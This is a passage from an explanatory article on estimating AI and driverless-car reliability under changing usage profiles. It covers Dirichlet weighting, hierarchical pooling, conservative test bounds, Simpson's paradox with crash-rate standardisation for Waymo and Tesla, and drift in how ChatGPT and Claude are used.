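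The same approach works for a usage model, where the uncertain quantities are the probabilities of moving between states. *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes* presents a quick way to calculate how uncertainty about many of these probabilities affects the reliability predicted from a Markov chain. For a small chain, recalculating by hand is enough. In the chatbot example, each follow-up led to another with probability 0.5, and 4.8% of sessions contained a failure. If the company had observed only 100 follow-ups, 50 of which led to another, a 95% interval for that probability would run from 0.4 to 0.6, and the share of sessions with a failure would be between 4.2% and 5.6%.

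### Ranges from a small log

A range based on staff opinion is hard to defend to an outsider, but a company with a log can derive the range from the counts. The usual tool is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which describes uncertainty about a set of weights that add up to one, much as a beta distribution describes uncertainty about a single rate. Its parameters act like counts of imaginary demands of each kind, which the assessor adds to the real counts.

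The difficulty is deciding how to divide the imaginary demands among the conditions. Giving each condition one of them seems neutral, but with 60 conditions this would add 60 imaginary demands, which could outweigh a small log. The *imprecise Dirichlet model*, published by the statistician Peter Walley in 1996, fixes the total number of imaginary demands, s, and allows every way of dividing them. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend it for AI systems. If m of the M demands in the log fall under a condition, its average estimated weight lies between

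m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

The weight of a condition is lowest if none of the s imaginary demands belong to it and highest if they all do. If 3 of 100 pages are handwritten and s is 2, the weight of handwriting lies between 3/102 = 2.9% and 5/102 = 4.9%. The weight of a kind of page that never appeared in the log lies between 0 and 2.0%. With 30 handwritten pages out of 1,000, the range for handwriting narrows to 3.0% to 3.2%, so the choice of s matters only when the log is small.

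The range for the overall error rate follows in the same way. If the 100 logged pages have the usual mixture, the extremes come from making both imaginary pages typed or both handwritten:

(100 × 2.25% + 2 × 1%) / 102 = 2.23%

(100 × 2.25% + 2 × 20%) / 102 = 2.60%

The range of 2.9% to 4.9% seriously understates the uncertainty in the weight. It covers only the doubt about how to divide the imaginary demands, and leaves out the chance that the 100 logged pages were unrepresentative. An ordinary 95% interval for 3 out of 100 runs from about 1.0% to 8.5%. Allowing for both kinds of doubt gives a weight of roughly 0.6% to 9.8%, and an overall error rate between 1.8% and 3.5%. That is almost as wide as the range the staff guessed.

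### A single distribution for weights and error rates

Ranges don't show which values within them are more likely, and combining the worst value of everything can be very pessimistic. Pietrantuono and colleagues instead use one distribution for the weights and another for each error rate, then combine them. Each error rate has the beta distribution described earlier. The weights have a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all start at 1, and the assessor adds each condition's count to its parameter as requests arrive. The average overall error rate is

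E[w₁]E[e₁] + E[w₂]E[e₂] + … + E[wₙ]E[eₙ]

where E means the average value. The full distribution also gives the probability that the overall error rate exceeds a limit, which is often what the person deciding wants to know.

In one worked example, a service handles 4,000 requests of five kinds and fails on five requests. Two of those failures are among the 300 requests of the first kind, which gives that kind the highest estimated error rate, about 1%. Before launch, the assessor assumed that the first kind would make up 10% of use, which would give an overall error rate of 0.26%. If it made up 40%, with the increase taken from the share of the most reliable kind, the overall rate would be 0.52%. In the log, the first kind makes up 7.5% of requests, and the overall rate is 0.25%.

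Adding 100 more requests with an unusual mixture and four failures raises the estimate to 0.34%. Nearly all of that rise comes from the failures. Recalculating with the new weights and the old error rates still gives 0.25%, because 100 requests hardly change weights based on 4,000.

An assessor can check in advance whether uncertainty in the weights will matter. With M pages in the log, it adds a variance of about

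[w₁(e₁ − ē)² + w₂(e₂ − ē)² + … + wₙ(eₙ − ē)²] / M

to the overall error rate, where ē is the overall error rate itself. For the document reader, a log of 100 pages adds a standard error of 0.35 points, almost as much as the 0.40 points from testing, and the two together come to 0.53. A log of 1,000 pages adds only 0.11 points, and the total is 0.41. Sorting pages by type is much cheaper than checking whether the model read them correctly, so the company can usually afford a log large enough for this source of error to stop mattering. The formula assumes that the logged pages are a random sample of future use, and a larger log won't help if they aren't.

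Pietrantuono and colleagues tried the method on five web services that process text. They sent each service 500 test requests, spread evenly over four to six conditions. They then created a "true" profile by shifting each weight at random by up to 0.3 and rescaling, and sent 2,500 requests drawn from it. They used another 10,000 requests to measure the actual failure rate.

| Service | Estimate from even testing | Estimate after 2,500 requests in use | Actual failure rate |
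|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 9.0% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Renku | 28.9% | 26.5% | 24.9% |
| Sonnet (unrelated to Claude) | 9.4% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Idyl E3 | 18.8% | 18.3% | 18.2% |
| Verso | 21.3% | 20.3% | 19.8% |

The average error of the estimates fell from 2.4 points to 0.5. The wrong profile made the estimate for Prose more than twice the actual rate, but hardly affected the one for Idyl E3. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better weights, because the 2,500 requests also provided more evidence about the error rates. Pietrantuono and colleagues also ran it only once per service. Their method learned the weights and the error rates from the same requests because each response showed whether the service had failed, without anyone checking it. For the document reader, only pages that someone has checked could update the error rates.

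### Letting conditions inform one another

Pietrantuono and colleagues assume that learning about the error rate in one condition gives no information about the others, and they list this as a limitation. But a language model's poor results on one kind of programming task are a reason to expect poor results on another. HIP-LLM, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues proposed in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, accounts for this with the partial pooling described earlier.

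The method has three levels. Subdomains, such as basic Python and data-science code, belong to domains, such as coding, and the domains make up the whole model. Each subdomain's success rate comes from a beta distribution whose average is μ and whose strength is ν, and all the subdomains in a domain share the same μ and ν. If both were known, the average estimate for a subdomain with C successes in N tests would be

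(C + μν) / (N + ν)

so ν works like a number of imaginary tests. With μ = 0.8 and ν = 30, a subdomain that passed all of 20 tests would get an estimate of 88%, and one that passed all of 1,000 tests would get 99.4%. In practice the method estimates μ and ν from the results of every subdomain in the domain. Different domains have separate values, so failures in coding don't affect the estimate for reasoning. The weights then combine subdomains into domains and domains into a figure for the whole model.

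Assessors still have to say which values of μ and ν are plausible before testing, but HIP-LLM lets them give a set of answers instead of one. The average μ has a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and ν has a gamma distribution (a common choice for positive quantities) with parameters c and d. In the experiments, a and b each ranged from 1 to 12, and c and d from 1 to 25. The program repeats the calculation for many combinations of these parameters and reports the lowest and highest results as an *envelope*. These fairly loose ranges allow an average success rate before testing of 8% to 92% and an average ν of at most 25, so a few hundred tests per subdomain would largely override them.

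An assessor should check that the corners of the chosen set still match the original belief. In one illustration, an assessor believes that the success rate in a domain is between 80% and 90%, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate this into values of a from 8 to 18 and of b from 2 to 4. But this set also includes a = 8 with b = 4, which gives an average success rate of 67%.

The method can treat the weights as uncertain too, but the published experiments use fixed ones. To see how much the weights matter, the team recalculated the reasoning results with three mixtures of two reading-comprehension benchmarks, BoolQ and the harder RACE-H. As noted earlier, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The paper shows the results as curves, so the percentages below are weighted averages calculated from the published scores.

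| Share of RACE-H in the mixture | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

The same change in use lowers GPT-4o's score by 29 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by only 5. A company that can't predict its mixture of tasks might reasonably prefer a model with similar scores across tasks, even if another has a slightly higher average.

The mixtures are invented. The middle one, 51.7%, is the share of RACE-H questions in the two datasets combined. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that such proxies are unsuitable for real deployments and serve here to demonstrate the method. Both models are also old by 2026 standards.

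GPT-4o's score on RACE-H is suspicious as well. The paper's table of scores puts it below GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family that scored 82.0%, but the paper's description of its RACE-H curves puts GPT-4o above GPT-4o mini. If GPT-4o had also scored 82%, its accuracy would have fallen only from 90% to 83% as the mixture changed. The example illustrates the arithmetic well, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

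### Three models and a vote

Some AI systems combine several models, and uncertainty about each model then carries through to the system. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated this for their chemical-hazard pipeline. Three models read the same page, and the system keeps each hazard code that a majority of them report. The calculation starts with HIP-LLM's range for each model in each condition and counts the vote as wrong whenever at least two models fail. The program that counts the votes can also fail, so within each condition

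system failure rate = v + (1 − v)Φ

where v is the probability that the voting program fails and Φ is the probability that at least two models fail. However many good models a team adds, the system can't fail less often than v.

With the voting program's failure rate, v, at 0.1% and the assumed mixture of 20% single-code and 80% multiple-code substances, the system's estimated failure rate was between 3.6% and 6.2%. The range for GPT-5-mini alone was 0.05% to 3.6%, so adding two weaker models and a vote probably made the result worse. The estimate for the vote is pessimistic, though, because in the real runs the two weaker models never failed together and the vote was wrong only once in 90 runs. If v were 5%, the system's range would be 8.3% to 10.8%, little better than the range for the middle model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, alone.

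Tunctürk and colleagues then let the profile vary, with single-code substances making up anywhere from 5% to 35% of demands. The system's range widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. They concluded that, for this range of profiles, uncertainty about the models contributed more to the width than uncertainty about usage did.

That conclusion depends on the vote failing at fairly similar rates in the two conditions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest of the three models, by contrast fails on between 0.2% and 13.7% of single-code substances and between 42% and 44% of the rest. Applying the same looser profile to its published ranges widens its overall range from 3.8 points to 14.6. For a team using Qwen alone, finding out what people ask would be far more useful than running more tests on the same substances.

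The bigger problem is that these ranges, like the earlier one for GPT-5-mini, treat repeated runs on the same substance as independent. Tunctürk and colleagues tested only nine substances, and they warn that the 267 usable runs could be equivalent to as few as nine independent ones. When they counted each substance once, the system's range became 4.8% to 40.7%. That is 36 points wide, so the 1.2 points that the looser profile added matter little.

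### Testing against a change in the mixture

An assessor can also choose the tests so that the result holds for a range of mixtures. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out how to do this for nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when something goes wrong. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British power station, went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands.

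Their method applies when a system has passed every test. Suppose condition i has weight pᵢ in operation, nᵢ tests and an unknown failure rate qᵢ. If the failure rates were high, a clean result would be very unlikely, so at confidence 1 − α an assessor can rule out any rates for which

q₁n₁ + q₂n₂ + … + qₘnₘ > ln(1/α)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 3.0. The assessor then looks for the remaining combination of rates that would be worst for users. This means putting all of the allowed failures into the condition with the most use per test, which gives an upper bound of

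(largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes. The rarest class accounts for 0.2% of expected demands and gets 6 of the tests. If the profile is right, the upper bound on the system's failure rate is 0.10%. If the rare class instead makes up 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to 5.1%, or 4.0% by exact calculation, because six passes can't rule out a failure rate of 39% in that class. An extra 300 tests of the rare class, a tenth of the original total, bring the bound down to 0.22%. Running 300 extra tests in every class keeps it at 0.10%, as long as no class's weight is more than 10 percentage points higher than expected.

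Bishop and Povyakalo also warn against an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, ln(1/α) multiplied by the sum of pᵢ²/nᵢ. For the changed profile it gives about 0.6%, far below the exact bound of 4.0%. (They print 0.2%, apparently because they left out the factor ln(1/α).)

The document-reading company could use the method for a newer model that passes all of its tests. With 1,500 tests allocated in proportion to expected use, the upper bound is 0.20% for the expected mixture. But only 45 of those pages are handwritten, so if handwriting made up 10% of use, the bound would be 0.67%. Bishop and Povyakalo's rule is to add Nδ tests for a condition whose weight could be δ higher than expected, where N is the original number of tests. The company would need 1,500 × 0.07 = 105 more handwritten pages. The bound then stays at 0.20% for any share of handwriting up to 10%, provided that the share of typed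 pages offsets the change.

Protecting against every possible mixture takes many more tests. For a bound of 0.20% that holds whatever customers send, the model would have to pass about 1,500 tests on each of the three kinds of page, or 4,500 in total. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, had already derived bounds for a changed profile from how often each segment of a program's code runs, and some of them hold for any change. Bounds based on code segments are of little use for a neural network, which runs much the same code on every input.

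The 2016 formula applies only when no test fails. Most AI systems will fail at least once in 1,500 tests, so the formula suits narrower claims, such as how often the document reader changes an account number. Adding tests where the weight is uncertain works with or without failures. Ten thousand tests on typed pages don't show how well a model reads handwriting, even if handwriting was rare when the company last counted.

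## Comparing systems that are used under different conditions

Two overall error rates are comparable only if they use the same weights. Suppose the document-reading company runs an old model and a new one side by side. Its staff have noticed that the new model reads handwriting better, so they send it most of the handwritten pages. The results after 10,000 pages each, leaving out scans for simplicity, are as follows.

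| | Old model: pages | Old model: failures | New model: pages | New model: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 9,500 | 95 (1%) | 6,000 | 30 (0.5%) |
| Handwritten | 500 | 100 (20%) | 4,000 | 480 (12%) |
| All pages | 10,000 | 195 (1.95%) | 10,000 | 510 (5.1%) |

The new model fails less often on both kinds of page, but its overall error rate is 2.6 times the old model's because 40% of its pages are handwritten, compared with 5% of the old model's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A manager who compared only the overall error rates would drop the better model.

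### One set of weights for both systems

The remedy is *direct standardisation*, which applies the same weights to both systems' condition-specific error rates. Of the 20,000 pages, 77.5% were typed and 22.5% handwritten. With those weights, the old model's error rate is

0.775 × 1% + 0.225 × 20% = 5.3%

and the new model's is

0.775 × 0.5% + 0.225 × 12% = 3.1%

The new model would win with any other weights because it is better in both conditions. When each system is better in one condition, the weights decide the winner. A third model that fails on 0.5% of typed pages and 25% of handwritten ones beats the old model if handwriting makes up less than 9% of pages, and loses otherwise. The company should therefore set the weights before it sees the results, or a supplier could choose weights that favor its product.

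Standardisation corrects only for differences that the conditions capture. If staff sent the new model the least legible handwriting, its 12% error rate comes from harder pages than the old model's 20%, and no choice of weights can correct for that. Giving both models the same pages would remove the difference in difficulty. A driverless car and a human driver never meet exactly the same traffic on public roads, so comparisons of their crash rates depend on reweighting.

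### Reweighting human crash rates

Waymo runs a taxi service in several US cities with no driver in the car. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them Waymo employees, calculated how often human drivers would crash if they drove where Waymo's cars drive. They divided three counties into map cells of about 1.3 square kilometres. For each cell they worked out a human crash rate from 2022 police reports and federal traffic estimates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets (roads other than freeways). They then averaged these rates, weighted by Waymo's mileage:

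reweighted human rate = (m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + … + mₙhₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

where mᵢ is the number of miles that Waymo drove in cell i and hᵢ is the human crash rate there. This is direct standardisation with Waymo's own profile as the common weights. Waymo's crash rate needs no adjustment because it already reflects that profile, which is convenient, since Waymo has far too few crashes to calculate a rate for every cell.

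The calculation used 21.9 million miles driven up to June 2024. Reweighting raised the human rate of police-reported crashes in San Francisco from 5.86 to 8.08 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi with a rate of 6.5 would look worse than human drivers compared with the first figure and about 20% better compared with the second. The table gives the factor by which reweighting changed each human rate.

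| Outcome of the crash | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police report | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any reported injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Suspected serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

Fatal crashes are so rare that the uncertainty intervals for all three factors in the bottom row include 1, meaning no change.

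The factors depend on when Waymo drove as well as where. Its first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset neighbourhood, where human drivers crash less often than in the rest of the city, so the factor was below 1. An unadjusted benchmark would have made Waymo look safer than it was compared with human drivers at that stage, and less safe than it was after the service spread to the busier north-east.

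Time of day had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues could study it only in San Francisco, using traffic data from 2016. Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers, and the human rate of police-reported crashes in those hours was 1.25 times the average. Reweighting by hour alone raised the human rate by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for crashes with an airbag deployment. It lowered the rate of fatal crashes by 2%, with wide uncertainty. They couldn't adjust for place and hour together with these data. Multiplying the two factors for police-reported crashes gives 1.48, but that figure is valid only if the hour has the same effect in every neighbourhood. The same assumption was a problem for night and rain in the delivery-note example.

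*Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), a newer Waymo study, uses more detailed traffic data to match human driving to Waymo's by place, hour and day of the week together. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been on the same mixture of roads and times, and 189 of those avoided crashes fell between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the average, depending on the city and the day. Those hours make up 1.5% of human mileage, and Waymo reports that its own share is about four times as large. If 6% of Waymo's miles fall in those hours, they alone raise the human benchmark by 5% to 23%.

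### The comparison at 271 million miles

Waymo also publishes a running comparison, which covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The table gives the number of vehicles in crashes with any reported injury, per million miles.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
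| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The bottom row weights each city by Waymo's mileage there. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers, so it has a large influence on the overall figure. But any mixture of the five cities would give a reduction between 65% and 90%.

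Robotaxis' crash reductions relative to human drivers differ between cities mainly because human crash rates do, so two companies' percentages aren't comparable even if each company reweights its benchmark correctly. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 in the centre, and two robotaxi companies both have 1 everywhere. A company that drives 80% of its miles in the centre would have 81% fewer crashes than its human benchmark, while one that drives 20% of its miles there would have 64% fewer, even though their cars are equally safe.

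The running comparison adjusts for place but not for time of day, which probably understates the human rate because Waymo operates late hours. It also doesn't adjust for weather. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, for which Waymo's researchers have since developed separate benchmarks. The benchmark includes all drivers, even drunk or tired ones, and cars of every age. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring its effect on road safety as it stands, and that nobody has mileage figures for sober drivers alone. Vehicle age seems to matter little. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an analysis of insurance claims found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest vehicles.

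Reporting practices matter more. Waymo has to report even minor contact, whereas the US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this underreporting. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, where it also reports large reductions (82% and 95%).

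The two rates must also count the same thing. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which gives 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so if it compared its rate with the figure of 1.9, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look almost 1.8 times as dangerous.

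Waymo's staff designed this comparison, but other researchers can check it against public crash reports and the mileage that Waymo releases for each map cell. They can't do the same for its competitors, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (December 2025) that, to their knowledge, only Waymo had released both. IIHS, an insurance industry research institute, makes the same point about missing mileage in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types among crashes that occurred, so it can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do.

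### Figures that mix road types

Tesla has long published the average number of miles between crashes for cars using its driver-assistance software. For the third quarter of 2024, InsideEVs reported 7.08 million miles between crashes with Autopilot, 1.29 million for Tesla drivers not using it, and a US average of 670,000. As InsideEVs had pointed out about an earlier report, most people use Autopilot on highways, where there are few pedestrians and no crossings, while the US average covers every kind of road.

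Tesla's later figures give a US average of one major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere. If people drove half their miles on highways, the combined average would be about one every 756,000 miles. A driver-assistance system used only on highways would then appear about twice as safe as the average driver, even if it prevented no crashes.

Tesla now separates highway from non-highway driving in its comparison for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system that still needs a driver's attention. The federal databases it uses have no matching breakdown, so Tesla splits the national collision rate in the proportions it sees among its own manually driven cars. The company acknowledges that its assumptions may push the US average up or down. It argues that the best comparison is with manually driven Teslas, because the sensors and crash definitions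 are the same, and that this comparison leads to the same conclusion.

That comparison removes the differences in vehicles and reporting, but drivers still choose when to switch the system on, and each of the two classes of miles still contains plenty of variation. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objects that Tesla doesn't define "highway" clearly. State highways are often the most dangerous roads and interstates the safest, and their fatality rates can differ by a factor of five or more. He also notes that NHTSA puts fatality rates 1.92 times higher on rural roads, while Tesla's collision rate is 2.97 times higher off the highway. These figures measure different things, and *Not All Miles are Equal* found fatal crash rates 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways in 50 urban areas, which is much closer to Tesla's ratio. Tesla's split is plausible if "highway" mostly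 means freeways, but misleading if it includes many rural two-lane roads.

Critics have also disputed what Tesla counts as a crash. Electrek reports on a Reuters investigation in which Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher, compared airbag crashes in Teslas with those in all vehicles. He found that Teslas traveled about three times as many miles between crashes, whereas Tesla had claimed they were "10 times safer". Even his comparison is between cars with an average age of 4.1 years and a national fleet averaging 12.8 years. A letter from Senator Markey's office says Tesla has also used a revised methodology to claim "85% less crashes", which would mean about 6.7 times as many miles between crashes.

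None of these figures describes the software driving alone. The Next Web makes this point about a more recent Tesla figure of 5.3 million miles per crash, which covers supervised driving. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin appear to crash much more often. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, and concluded that human drivers do better by Tesla's own measure and by federal standards. With only 14 crashes, the 95% interval is wide, from about one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. The robotaxi reports also include minor bumps that human drivers seldom report, which probably exaggerates the gap. Waymo leaves minor crashes out of its main comparison for the same reason.

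### Do test scenarios need probabilities?

Besides logging road miles, developers test vehicles on chosen scenarios, such as a cyclist crossing at a junction, in simulation, on test tracks or on public roads. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that this practice can't yet establish how safe a vehicle is. A developer can cover every scenario on a list and still not know the probability of a crash in the next one the vehicle meets, because coverage doesn't reflect how often each scenario occurs on the road. The paper defines the probability of failure per scenario as a weighted sum of the failure probabilities for each type of scenario, with each type weighted by its frequency in real driving.

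Zhao and colleagues add that, as with debug and operational testing of other software, neither method always finds faults better. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests on a vehicle with one fault, which appears in 1% of the variations of one type of scenario. If the tests are split equally among 100 types, that type gets 100 tests, and there is a 37% chance that none of them reveals the fault. If the tests are instead drawn at random from real driving, and the type makes up 10% of it, about 1,000 tests would cover the type and would almost certainly reveal the fault. If the type makes up only 0.1% of real driving, the random tests would miss the fault 90% of the time. Equal testing is therefore more likely to find the fault when the scenario is rare, and random testing is more likely to find it when the scenario is common, though the fault in the common scenario causes 100 times as many failures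 on the road.

Defenders of scenario testing reply that driving enough miles is impossible. *SceML* (2021) accepts that distance-based testing gives the most reliable results, but cites an estimate that proving a vehicle safer than human drivers with 95% confidence would take almost 8 billion kilometres. Defenders therefore see scenarios as a more direct way to find and examine critical situations. Waymo's 271 million miles are about 5% of that distance. That is enough to measure injury crashes but not deaths, because only about three deaths would be expected over that distance at the US average of 1.20 per 100 million miles.

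The cost argument explains why developers need scenarios, and Zhao and colleagues don't propose abandoning them, but it doesn't show how often each scenario occurs. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence from Europe, lists over 230,000 tests of interactions with features such as traffic lights and roundabouts, with no safety-critical events. Even if the tests were independent, the true rate could be as high as one event in about 77,000 interactions (the 95% upper bound). For a car that met five such features per mile, that would be one event about every 15,000 miles. This estimate applies only if other roads resemble the test routes.

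Frequencies can be estimated by simulating ordinary traffic and letting scenarios arise at their natural rate. *TeraSim* (2025) did this with the planning module of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, over 2,000 times the human rate it used for comparison. The resulting weights are only as accurate as the simulator. Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator against a sample of real driving. In their hypothetical example, there are 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Their test requires 95% confidence that the two estimates are within 2 percentage points of each other, and here the probability is only 83%. After improvements, the simulator gives a rate of 2.9% and passes, and 50,000 further runs give an interval of 2.7% to 3.0%. The road sample alone is compatible with anything from about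 1.8% to 5.0%, so the narrower interval overstates how precisely the real rate is known. Zhao and colleagues accept that passing such a check doesn't prove a simulator faithful, and that developers would also need evidence about its physical models.

### What a comparison must disclose

According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), dividing crashes by miles doesn't by itself make a comparison valid, because geography, road type and operating conditions also have to match. A published comparison should therefore include the common weights and both systems' error rates in each condition, so that readers can substitute their own weights.

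Evaluators also need to state what share of the weight falls on conditions where one system has no data. Chen and colleagues left out map cells without human traffic figures, which could hardly affect the result because those cells held about 0.01% of Waymo's miles. But if 10% of the company's pages were in Arabic and only the new model had processed any, dropping those pages for both models would give a fair comparison for only the other 90%.

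Finally, readers need to know whose use the weights describe. Waymo's weights describe the trips its passengers take, many of them at night and in busy districts, so they are suited to estimating how many crashes the service has avoided so far. A city considering driverless cars for all its traffic would need weights based on every mile its residents drive, including commutes through suburbs where Waymo has driven very little.

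## How usage drift breaks the figure and how to respond

An overall error rate describes a system as people used it when the assessor measured the weights. *Usage drift* is any later change in that use. The document-reading company's model fails on 1% of typed pages, 5% of scans and 20% of handwritten pages, and the original weights of 80%, 17% and 3% gave an overall rate of 2.25%. Four kinds of drift could make that figure wrong, and new weights alone can't always correct it.

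### Four kinds of drift

A *mix shift* changes the weights but not the error rate within each condition. If handwriting grows from 3% to 10% of pages and typed pages fall to 73%, the overall error rate rises to 3.58%, as calculated earlier, which is 59% more failures per page. Because the error rates within each condition still hold, the company can correct the figure by recounting pages, without retesting the model. The precision of the corrected figure depends on how many pages of each condition were originally tested. With 500 per condition, the standard error stays at about 0.4 percentage points after the shift. If the company had tested in proportion to use, it would have only 45 handwritten pages, and the shift would raise the standard error from 0.37 to 0.67 points.

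A *within-condition shift* changes the demands within a condition, and therefore its error rate. Suppose customers start photographing handwritten forms with their phones instead of scanning them, and the model fails on 35% of the photographs. Handwriting still makes up 3% of pages, but the overall error rate is now 2.70%. If the company recounted its pages, it would get the same weights and the same wrong figure of 2.25%.

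The same event can be either kind of drift, depending on how the assessor defined the conditions. If the company had separated photographed handwriting from scanned handwriting and tested both, the arrival of the photographs would be a mix shift, and new weights would correct the figure. Logging input features that the profile doesn't use, such as file format, image resolution and language, therefore helps the company look for the feature that changed along with a condition's error rate.

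Drift can also bring in demands that fit no tested condition. Suppose the company takes on Greek customers and 2% of its pages are now in Greek, which the testers never included. If the other 98% keep their old mixture, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 2.2%, if the model reads every Greek page correctly, to 4.2%, if it misreads them all. The company may not notice the gap, because software that has to choose between "typed", "scanned" and "handwritten" will label a typed Greek page as typed, and the calculation will use the 1% error rate for typed pages.

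Finally, people may change what they use a system for depending on how well it works. Suppose a new version of the model lowers the error rate on handwriting from 20% to 12%. With the old weights, the overall error rate would fall to 2.01%. But if staff notice the improvement and send the model more handwriting, raising it to 15% of pages, the overall rate rises to 3.33%. If staff instead give up on the old model for handwriting and type those pages in themselves, its overall error rate falls to 1.70%, even though it reads handwriting no better. When use depends on performance in this way, an assessor can't assume that the profile of one version will hold for the next.

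### How fast AI use changes

Weights for AI systems can become outdated within months. Chatterji and colleagues tracked the topics of ChatGPT messages over a year. The last row of the table is 100% minus the other rows.

| Topic | Share in July 2024 | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
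| Multimedia | 2% | 7% |
| Everything else | 7% | 11% |

The categories that grew gained a total of 19 percentage points, so about a fifth of usage shifted in a year. If a model's error rates differed by up to 10 points between topics, that shift could change its overall error rate by up to 1.9 points. The shift was also uneven. Multimedia use jumped in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image-generation features, then fell back but stayed higher than before. An assessor who updated the weights during the jump would have given multimedia too much weight.

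ChatGPT messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025. Most of this change came from existing users, not from new users with different interests. This kind of change requires a recount even with Musa's layered profile, which can absorb a new mix of customers only if each group keeps its habits. Work messages also more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, while their share fell. A company that has to correct each failure by hand should therefore track the number of demands as well as the weights.

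Successive reports from Anthropic show similar movement on Claude. The September 2025 report describes eight months of change that coincided with better models, new product features and a broader group of users, which makes it hard to identify a single cause. According to the January 2026 report, computing and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, while educational tasks grew from 9% in January to 15% in November. The share of "directive" conversations, in which users hand over a task with little further discussion, rose from 27% in January to 39% in August and then fell to 32% in November, so projecting the earlier rise forward would have overestimated the November share.

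Some of these changes are seasonal. Anthropic found that coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, while personal use grew from 35% to 42%. It attributes part of the fall to students' winter breaks and suggests that a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users. Conditions that make up a small share of use can change faster. In traffic from businesses that build on Claude, the shares of automated sales outreach and automated market trading each at least doubled in those three months.

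Drift can also change what counts as one demand. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out by itself, whereas a year earlier most were conversations. When people use Claude to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation in its chat and office products has 13 rounds of exchange, while the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has one human prompt. An error rate per reply, measured on conversations, has no simple equivalent for a long task. Reweighting the conditions can't convert one into the other, so the assessor has to redefine the demand and retest.

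Even within chat, conversation length depends on the topic. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* finds that topic shares changed substantially over time, with growth in conversational, reflective and personal use. Conversations about translation averaged 1.35 turns and requests for an image 1.08, while conversations about learning, advice and reflection were longer. A shift towards longer conversations can raise the share of conversations that contain a failure even if the error rate per turn stays the same.

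### What these shifts do to error rates

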